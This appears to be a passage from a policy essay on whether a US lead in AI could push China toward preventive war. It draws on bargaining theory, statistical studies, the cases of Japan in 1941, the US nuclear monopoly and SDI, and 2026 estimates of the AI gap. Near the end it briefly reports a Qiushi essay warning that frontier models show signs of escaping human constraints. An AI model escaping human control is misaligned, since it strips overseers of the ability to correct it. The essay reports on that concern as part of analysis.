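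The main objection to Copeland is that most declining states respond in ways other than war. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power suffered acute relative decline. Between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, meaning they cut their commitments, spent less on their armed forces or leaned more on allies, and retrenchment often worked. Parent goes further in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*, calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace". MacDonald and Parent also found that the rate of decline explains how much a state retrenches and in what form. If faster decline brings deeper retrenchment, this runs against the bargaining models, in which a faster shift makes war more attractive. The two findings may be compatible, however, because MacDonald and Parent identified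 decline from rankings of economic output, where states tend to slip by a few places or a few per cent. A government can adjust to that, but there is no record of a great power adjusting to the loss of most of its military strength within two years.

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley make a third prediction in *Danger Zone* (2022), a book about China. They argue that a challenger is most dangerous when a long rise has stalled. Fast growth gives it ambitions and the weapons to pursue them, but then its economy slows, its rivals unite against it, and its leaders decide to take what they can before it is too late. Brands and Beckley thought that China's ageing population, debts and growing number of opponents had brought it to this point, and that the 2020s would be the decade of greatest risk. An American breakthrough in AI would fit their account, since it could end China's hopes of catching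 up even if the Chinese economy were doing well.

Their historical cases are open to question. They treat imperial Germany as a power that had peaked, but its economy was still growing faster than Britain's before 1914, and it was Russia's growth that frightened its generals. The Soviet economy stalled in the 1970s, and although Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the leaders who took power in the 1980s retreated almost everywhere. Whether China has peaked is also far from settled. Still, the argument has one advantage over the other two here, because it concerns a state in China's actual position, strong but second and afraid that its chance is passing.

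All three theories grew out of the economic history of the last two centuries, when the balance between large states usually changed slowly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. If AI caused one, it would fall well outside the range of evidence behind each theory.

### Statistical tests of the preventive motive

Historians can find preventive reasoning behind a fair number of wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, which classified 79 major interstate wars, estimates that 29% of them (about 23) were preemptive, preventive or both. But we can't infer much about the risk of war from this figure, because it leaves out every occasion on which a government had the same motive and stayed at peace.

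In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) noted that nobody had yet measured how common the preventive motive is in general or how much it contributes to war. Lemke defined the motive in a way that could be applied across many pairs of states, counted how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. In both types of pair studied, the motive was frequently present but had no consistent effect on whether the states fought.

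One explanation is that preventive motives are widespread but seldom lead to war, since some state is always gaining on another and few rising states are attacked. Another is that the test relied on past army sizes and steel production, while declining states act on what their leaders expect. Bell and Johnson made this second argument in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power, then used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a future war, as a proxy for leaders' expectations. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. The commitment problem implies this result, which is the best general evidence that the mechanism operates between real governments.

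A growing lead does not necessarily make war likely. In any given year, far fewer than one in a thousand pairs of states start a war, so even if the risk rose several-fold, it would remain low for most pairs. Forecasts drawn from past trends are also a questionable guide to what leaders believe about a new technology, since no such forecast would have predicted the atomic bomb from American output in 1939.

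In *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), Krainin and several colleagues extended Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992. They found evidence that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt, even though expensive credit also makes war harder to pay for. A plausible reason is that a rising state can borrow against its future strength to offer its rival early concessions and avoid war, and high interest makes this more expensive. If so, the finding indirectly supports the bargaining account.

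Their theoretical result matters more for AI. They found that the most dangerous shifts in power are improbable but extreme, so a small chance that the other side will become overwhelmingly strong can be more dangerous than the near certainty that it will become slightly stronger. Many people in Beijing and Washington regard superintelligence as this kind of unlikely but extreme shift, so doubts about whether it will ever arrive are less reassuring than they seem. However, the evidence on debt doesn't test this part of the theory.

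In *Unfair Fights*, Robert Schub asked which declining states are most likely to act. In Fearon's formula, the shift in power needed for war is the same whether the two sides start out equal or one is far stronger. Schub changed the model to let the cost of war depend on the enemy, since fighting China costs more than fighting tiny Nauru. He also assumed that leaders dislike gambles and will give something up to avoid a war that could go either way. With both changes, a declining state that is much stronger than its rival needs only a small shift to prefer war, while one that starts near parity needs a large one.

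Schub tested this mainly on 113 observations of pairs in which one state had a nuclear programme and its rival could therefore expect to lose ground, and also on 16 shifts in capability among major powers. He measured relative strength by military spending. Moving from a fairly even pair (Egypt and Iraq from 1976, where the share was 0.44) to a lopsided one (the United States and Iraq from 1987, at 0.98) raised the probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. Schub took this as good news for the United States and China, because preventive conflict between near-equals would require a very large shift in power.

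The same reasoning applies to AI, even though the roles are reversed. China would be the declining side and would start at best equal to the United States, so on Schub's account only a very large shift in power would push it to war. The risk therefore depends on whether AI would produce a shift that large. However, the effect Schub measured mostly concerns strong states confronting weaker ones with nuclear programmes, so it is better evidence of what the United States might do to a small country building dangerous AI than of what China might do to the United States.

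None of these tests treats the preventive motive as sufficient by itself. Levy, in *Preventive War*, explains that in the purest version of the theory, the particular quarrel between two states is secondary because they are really fighting over power. Yet Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive caused alone. There has always been another factor, such as a territorial dispute, an ally in trouble or a war already under way. Levy also points out that a rival about to cross a military threshold, such as acquiring a decisive weapon, alarms a government more than one whose economy is growing by an extra 2% a year.

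### Japan in 1941

Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of an autocracy attacking a stronger democracy because it expected to fall further behind. The army and navy dominated Japan's government, and no civilian minister could overrule them.

Japan's navy had worried about its size relative to the American fleet for 20 years. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage of 60% of the American total. Many Japanese admirals had wanted 70% because they believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% larger than the defender's to win. With Japan at 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger, which fell short of that margin, but with Japan at 60% it would be 67% larger. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and built as fast as it could.

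In July 1940, a month after the fall of France, Congress authorised an expansion of the US navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would have slightly over 70% of American strength in late 1941, 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The Americans had to divide their ships between two oceans, so for the moment Japan had the stronger fleet in the Pacific. But American mills produced more than ten times as much steel as Japanese ones, so Japan could not reverse the trend by building more ships.

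This slow decline became urgent in 1941, when Japan lost most of its oil supply. Japan bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. Within days the freeze had become a complete oil embargo, which the British and the Dutch joined. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less if it went to war.

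At conferences in Tokyo in the autumn of 1941, Japan's leaders repeatedly argued that war was better now than later. In early September the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told his colleagues that Japan still had a chance of winning a war but that he feared the chance would disappear with time. General Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, told the emperor's conference of 5 November that in two years the military would have no oil and ships would stop moving. He feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Yet in July Nagano had admitted to the emperor that he was unsure whether Japan could win at all. Japan planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hope that the Americans would settle before their new ships arrived.

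All three general theories have trouble explaining Japan's 1941 attack on the United States. Japan was nowhere near parity with the United States except in ships at sea, so Organski's theory does not predict an attack. Copeland expects the attacker to be a dominant state in decline, and Japan was declining but far from dominant. Brands and Beckley's theory fits better, though American rearmament and an embargo cornered Japan more than any natural slowing of its economy did.

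The case also supports Levy's point that other causes are always present. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States would restore the oil only if Japan withdrew. The army thought withdrawal would throw away everything its soldiers had died for. Without the war in China, there would probably have been no embargo. Tojo's fear that Japan would become third-class is an equally good example of the concern with standing that Lebow describes and of fear for the country's safety. Japanese leaders do not seem to have separated the two.

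### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. For those four years, a democracy was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet built, and its main rival was a dictatorship with strong reason to fear it.

Stalin understood the change at once. He is said to have told the scientists in charge of his project that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power. On 20 August he set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, and gave it almost unlimited money and labour. Soviet spies in the American programme supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In public Stalin pretended not to care, telling a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

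Stalin never tried to attack in the early years of the American nuclear monopoly, and he had few useful ways to do so. Soviet bombers couldn't reach the plants in Tennessee and Washington State where the Americans made their bombs. The Red Army could probably have overrun much of western Europe, but that would have left the American programme untouched and given the Americans a reason to use their atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had also just lost around 27 million people, and by 1948 Stalin had cut his armed forces from more than 11 million to about 3 million.

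The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and perhaps 50 two years later, most of them unassembled and difficult to deliver. A few Americans argued for striking the Soviet Union while it was still defenceless, but President Truman never adopted the idea. Most importantly, Soviet scientists could expect to catch up, so Stalin needed to get through several dangerous years, after which the shift in power would largely reverse.

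In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads and railways into West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. *Book Review Roundtable*, in which several scholars discuss Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*, covers why states without nuclear weapons challenge states that have them. Avey, who includes Berlin among his cases, argues that a state with weak conventional forces can have an advantage in such disputes because it poses too little threat to make a nuclear strike seem worthwhile. It can push quite hard as long as it stays below that point. In Berlin, Soviet forces harassed the American and British aircraft that supplied the city but didn't shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

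In a statistical study of deterrence that also examines the Berlin blockade, Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that nuclear weapons and the balance of forces influence the decisions of both attackers and defenders, but that increases in many such factors don't steadily raise or lower the likelihood of war. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American nuclear monopoly made Soviet leaders more careful about using force and less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. If an American lead in AI affected Beijing in the same way, it would lead to more confrontations and more stubborn negotiating without any decision to go to war, though the confrontations would still risk a war that neither side had chosen.

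### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was supposed to shoot them down in flight, possibly with lasers in orbit. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. He reasoned that a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so the United States could strike without fearing retaliation.

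SDI drew on an American lead in computing and electronics, which makes it the closest of the three cases to AI. Soviet commanders knew how far behind they were. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power rested on computers, that small children played with them in the United States, and that the Soviet defence ministry didn't have one in every office. He doubted the country could catch up without an economic revolution.

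Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer seems to have alarmed some of them in November 1983. The danger was a preemptive Soviet attack, and it had begun before Reagan's SDI speech. No evidence has come to light that Soviet leaders considered going to war to stop SDI.

Soviet physicists, among them Yevgeny Velikhov, advised that the Soviet Union could defeat any likely American missile shield with decoys, extra missiles or weapons aimed at the orbiting stations, all at a small fraction of the shield's cost. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, who worked from Soviet documents, found that the weapons industry nonetheless won approval in 1985 for a large set of its own space and missile-defence projects. Few of them produced results. A prototype laser platform launched in May 1987 failed to reach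 orbit, and by then the government had accepted the scientists' view.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept SDI in the laboratory for ten years, but Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for a deal on SDI, and the two men signed one that December. The Soviet Union still had about 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads, so he could put off dealing with a missile defense that the United States had not yet built, and never did build in anything like the form Reagan had described.

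### Why only Japan attacked

The most obvious difference is nuclear weapons. In 1941 nobody had them, and Japanese leaders could imagine a limited war that ended in a settlement. By 1983 a war would have destroyed the Soviet Union. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found a similar effect in a laboratory bargaining game. Preventive wars almost disappeared when fighting was very costly and the rising player made a large enough first offer. Smaller shifts in power also reduced them, as did letting the players communicate or meet repeatedly. But the destructiveness of nuclear war can't fully explain the Soviet cases, because in 1945 only the United States had the bomb, which should have made the Soviet Union more afraid of the future as well as more afraid of war.

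Both Soviet governments had an alternative to war. Stalin could build a bomb and Gorbachev could build decoys, and both had several years to do it. Tojo's government knew when its oil would run out and had no substitute. It could also gain oil by attacking, because the Japanese navy could reach the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. A Soviet attack in 1946 or 1984 would not have brought Moscow any closer to an atomic bomb or a computer industry.

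And the alternative that the Americans offered Japan was humiliating. It could have its oil back if it gave up a war that it had fought for four years. Nobody asked Stalin or Gorbachev for anything comparable at the moment when they were weakest. (Gorbachev gave up eastern Europe a few years later, but mostly for reasons of his own.)

China's position resembles Japan's in one respect and the Soviet Union's in most others. American controls on chips restrict an input that China can't yet fully replace, as the oil embargo did to Japan. But a shortage of advanced chips only slows Chinese AI, whereas a shortage of oil would have stopped Japan's ships. China also has its own engineers, chip industry and nuclear arsenal. The Soviet cases are the better guide if Chinese leaders believe that they can catch up or find a countermeasure as cheap as decoys. They would be a poor guide if each generation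 of AI helps its owner build the next, as Amodei fears, because waiting, which worked for Stalin, would then leave China further behind every year.

Three cases are too few to estimate how likely a state that is falling behind is to attack. Even if the cases were independent and randomly chosen, one attack in three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the underlying rate. They aren't independent, because two involve the same country, and they weren't randomly chosen. All three are famous because they were dangerous, so the sample leaves out the many rivals that fell behind and drew little attention. The cases also differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate one cause. If Japan had possessed nuclear weapons, or the Soviet Union had depended on American oil, either might have acted differently.

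Japan is only one case, but it shows that a government can knowingly attack a country with a far larger economy, even when it has reasonably accurate figures for both sides and doubts that it can win a long war. An argument that Chinese leaders would never start a war they expected to lose must therefore rest on something that Japan lacked, most plausibly nuclear weapons. The Soviet cases are less informative about the worst possibility with AI, because Soviet leaders did not conclude in either case that they could no longer catch up or find an answer.

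## How large, fast and visible an AI power shift would be

A government decides whether to attack based on what it expects a rival's AI to do, long before anyone can measure the AI's effects. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) name four variables that shape the decision: the expected shift in power, how well each way of preventing it would work, what the government would lose by trying each one, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. They count harsh demands from a stronger rival as conflict, so a government could see conflict as inevitable without expecting an invasion.

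Fearon's and Powell's models already include the size of the power shift and the losses from war. They treat the other two variables as certain, assuming that a war settles the dispute for good and that the stronger state always uses its strength to demand more. Real governments can doubt both assumptions. Suppose China would lose 40, out of a stake worth 100, if the United States fully exploited an AI lead. If Chinese leaders think there is an even chance of that, their expected loss is 20. Sabotage with a 30% chance of preventing the lead would save them 6 on average, so it would be worth trying only if the expected losses from it, including from American retaliation, were below 6. Leaders who were certain that the United States would fully exploit its lead and that sabotage would prevent it would accept losses of up to 40.

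These compounding doubts help to explain why Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though they think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent it. In passages from the RAND version quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they say war is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

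### How much AI could change

The largest estimates come from people who expect superintelligence. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could quickly advance military technology by decades, and that whoever had superintelligence would dominate whoever did not. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons destroyed much of Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost about 300 people.

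The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks that better technology brings easy victory. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studied the war in the 1990s, concluded that technology alone could not explain such a lopsided result. Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly, and advanced weapons made their mistakes fatal. A more skilful army would have lost less to the same weapons. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the advantage of having AGI first is also easy to overstate, because armies adapt to whatever their enemies do, which limits the easy victories open to even a perfect intelligence.

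A sudden advantage is easiest to imagine in software, because nobody would have to build a factory or a ship first. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee in 2025 that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so good at finding flaws that the victim could not retaliate in kind. But a government could not fully test such an attack against the real target, so a cautious one would hesitate to rely on it.

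The possible shift in the odds also depends on what the two sides are fighting over. In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported on 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion failed in most of them, with heavy losses on all sides. If the American side already has about an 80% chance of winning, AI can add at most 20 points. Under Powell's condition, a 20-point shift makes war unavoidable only if the war would destroy less than a sixth of the prize, which is hard to believe of a war over Taiwan.

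The possible shift is larger if Chinese leaders think the dispute is over whether the Communist Party governs China. The United States has almost no chance of overthrowing the party by force today, so that chance could rise by up to nearly 100 percentage points. An AI lead that hardly changed the outcome of a war over Taiwan could therefore frighten Chinese leaders a great deal if it seemed to make overthrowing the party feasible.

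### The gap in late 2026

Analysts disagree about how far ahead the United States is, partly because they use different units. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, measures the gap in months, as do the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Others give a percentage difference in performance, including Stanford University's AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper published in English, also gives a figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

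| Source | Period | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | May fall up to 9 months behind |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

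The percentages make the countries look nearly equal, but eight months is a long time in AI. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by that spring, helps explain the discrepancy. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

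That difference nearly disappears on well-known public tests, where the best models are close to full marks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96% and DeepSeek's model 90%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 78% and 44%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the outcome, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen.

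Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap again. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in Moonshot's published results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Cyber capability matters more to a military planner than most of what the general rankings measure.

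The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% by the same count, roughly fourteen times as much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures electrical power, and puts China's share at about 11%, presumably because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so a fourteenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth.

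None of the model comparisons covers unreleased models. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If an American company's best internal model were six months ahead of anything it had released, an apparent lead of eight months would really be 14 months, minus however far Chinese companies' internal models were ahead of their own releases. As companies delay releases for safety reasons, the gap between public models could even shrink while the real gap grew.

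### How fast a lead could grow

If AI does the work of AI research, a lead can widen quickly even while the gap in calendar time stays the same. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead when AI triples the pace of its research, and a Chinese lab on the same path reaches that point eight months later. In those eight months, the American lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, while the Chinese lab makes eight months' worth. The American lead grows from eight months' worth of progress to 24 and stays there once both labs are moving at the faster pace, although the Chinese lab is still eight months behind in calendar time.

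A milder speed-up has already happened. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that its index of the most capable models has risen by 14 points a year since then, while models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag amounts to about 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

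It is unclear how much further this could go. IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but concludes that it is less well understood how much this automation would accelerate AI. AI can increase the number of researchers much faster than the number of chips they need to run experiments. A shortage of chips would slow acceleration in both countries, but more so in China. With a fourteenth of America's computing power, China could run far fewer AI researchers, even if each one was as good as its American counterpart.

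Military power usually takes longer to build than an AI model. The United States awarded the F-35 fighter contract in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Even if an AI system could have designed the aircraft in a month, people would still have had to build it, test it and train the pilots. But peacetime procurement exaggerates the delay. Ukraine increased its drone production from a few thousand a year to well over a million within about three years of the Russian invasion. Cheap weapons and software can spread through an army much faster than fighters and submarines, and AI seems most likely to improve them first.

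The pace also matters because negotiation is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles. If AI changed the balance of power within a year, Washington and Beijing would have much less time to find a bargain of the kind Chadefaux describes.

### Whether a lead would last

American leads in AI have not lasted long in the past few years. The gap that Epoch AI measured has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has narrowed its lag in top-tier AI from as much as five years to a few months. Chinese developers have an easier task because they already know what is possible. They can also learn from published research or train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. American companies regard some of these practices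 as theft.

China also has many developers capable of following the American leaders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that keep overtaking one another. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

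Theft could shorten the lag further. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that frontier companies remain years away from reliably keeping out a sophisticated state. He concludes that, by default, other states will not be far behind the United States, and that their main constraint is the computing power to adapt and run the systems. A stolen model would therefore be worth less in China than in America. If the military value of AI comes from running millions of copies at once, theft would give China equally capable copies but not the computing power to run as many of them.

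All of these routes work best on models that American companies release. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. If American companies used their strongest models mainly to build the next ones, China would lose some of its cheapest ways of catching up just as AI progress sped up, and the past record would be a poor guide to how far behind it would be.

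The evidence so far suggests that China's prospects of catching up are much closer to Stalin's in 1946 than to Japan's in 1941. Chips are the main reason this could change.

### Uncertainty and the decision to build

Somebody has to choose to build an AI system, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that the bargaining models predict something different when a shift in power depends on such a choice. If everyone can see what a state is building, a large and rapid shift should not cause war, because the threat of attack deters the state from building. War requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing.

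A simplified example shows why. State A loses 10 if it starts a weapons programme. If the programme succeeds, A gains 40 in later bargaining and State B loses 40. B can stop the programme by attacking, but then B loses 10 and A loses another 20. If B is sure to notice the programme, A would lose 30 in total by starting it, so A does not start it and B has no reason to attack.

Now suppose that B might not notice that A is building. If B never attacks without proof, A gains from building whenever B's chance of noticing is below one half, so B can't always wait for proof. B loses 10 by attacking and 40 by missing a real programme, so it will attack once it puts the chance of a hidden programme above one in four. In equilibrium, A builds just often enough to keep B's estimate at one in four, so three out of four of B's attacks without proof hit a state that is building nothing.

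This problem is worse when B has less to lose by attacking. If B would lose only 4, it would attack on a suspicion of one in ten, and nine out of ten such attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro drew the same conclusion and illustrated it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was supposed to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

When an attack would leave B worse off than the shift itself, A can build openly and B tolerates it. The American AI effort looks like this so far. The companies announce that they are trying to build AGI and publish the size of their data centres, and China has not attacked them. In the model's terms, Chinese leaders either think war would leave China worse off than an American lead would, or doubt that a decisive lead is coming.

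However, AI fits the model imperfectly. Chinese leaders already know that the United States is building AI. They need to know how capable the next system will be, which the Americans don't know either until they have trained it. China also can't easily threaten the United States into stopping, because companies are building AI mostly to sell it, and no clear line separates a commercial system from a dangerous one. And while B in the example never sees signs of a programme that doesn't exist, China might see signs of progress that hasn't happened, because AI companies have good reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors.

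Outsiders can partly observe a country's AI capacity, because frontier training needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Brundage argues that governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. Even an exact count would be an incomplete measure of AI power, because a company may control chips in another country, the same chips can have civilian or military uses, and a better algorithm gets more from each chip.

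Spies can learn some of what isn't public. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says China is likely to follow American projects closely and that American security is probably not good enough to stop it. If so, Beijing's beliefs about American progress should usually be fairly accurate. Better security would protect the models from theft and sabotage, but it would also give China more reason to fear an American lead by making that lead more durable and harder to see.

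### Ambiguity against speed

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about the pace of AI development. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI. States that can't tell what a rival has or intends will assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to judge than missiles because progress lies in data, code and private computer clusters. Kreps argues that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. AGI might also help governments foresee how a crisis could escalate.

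Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry take shortcuts on safety, and a government that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though it is mostly preventive in the sense used here. He argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and thinking about deterrence.

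Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about forecasts. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's timetable.

They also have different causes of war in mind. Openness can reduce the private information Kreps describes, but it would not solve a commitment problem and could make it worse. Debs and Monteiro give Kreps some support, since hidden programmes prompt the attacks in their model, but only because a state can deter a programme it sees in time. China probably can't deter American companies from training better models.

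Kreps assumes both speed and moderate openness, but the two may not go together. A company that races ahead and keeps its best model internal is fast without being open, which is the worst combination under either account. If so, the case for openness is stronger than the case for racing, because governments could publish test results and warn each other of major advances at almost any pace of development.

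### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

These facts can lead to war only if leaders in Beijing notice them and are frightened by what they imply. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the risk of conflict over AI depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. Persuading leaders to take AI seriously could therefore also make them more dangerous. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reprinted in Argentina, explains that uncertainty about what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a distant and unclear threat.

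Chinese policy has mostly treated AI as a technology to put to use. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, did call for attention to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of users in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government would probably have put less weight on adoption if it expected one breakthrough to decide everything.

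Opinion among Chinese technologists is more varied. IAPS reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, one of the best known of these doubters, left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to found an AGI institute in Beijing. He thinks language models will not lead to AGI, yet he has urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. Others share the American companies' goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company aims at AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal.

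Chinese leaders who doubt that current AI methods will work have no reason to stop American companies from pursuing them, so this scepticism lowers the risk of war while it lasts. But it might be more dangerous in the long run than steady worry, because if the sceptics are wrong, Beijing might discover this only when the gap is already large and there is less time to respond peacefully.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become more serious. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI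 rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet that authoritative.

The essay makes it harder to argue that the party regards superintelligence as an American fantasy. But the essay warns that humans will lose control of AI, which is different from fearing life under American terms. A leader who fears losing control of AI has reason to seek an agreement with Washington, since an American loss of control would hurt both countries. The same fear could also justify sabotage if an agreement looked impossible. Beijing may worry less about the American lead itself if it believes the 3% gap that China Daily published in October.

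Published statements are limited evidence of what Xi Jinping and his colleagues think in private. These leaders have reasons to sound confident at home and responsible abroad, and to hide any fear that Washington could exploit, as Stalin did when he made light of the atomic bomb.

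## What the lagging autocracy could do, and what nuclear weapons change

If Chinese leaders came to fear an American lead in AI, they could respond without going to war by copying, stealing or sabotaging American systems. They could also threaten the United States into slowing down, or move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The most serious option would be an attack on the American mainland. In general, the options that could set American AI back the most are also the most likely to end in nuclear war.

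### Copying and stealing

The cheapest response is to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy whatever works. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller calls this a "fast follower" strategy. China's leaders might not mind the Americans reaching AGI first if they thought China would make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. A government following this strategy would have good reason not to attack American laboratories, because they would be producing the research it hoped to copy.

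This is close to what Chinese companies do now. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that in most reports on official Chinese thinking, Beijing sees a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. But copying could work for years and then fail suddenly if American companies kept their best models to themselves.

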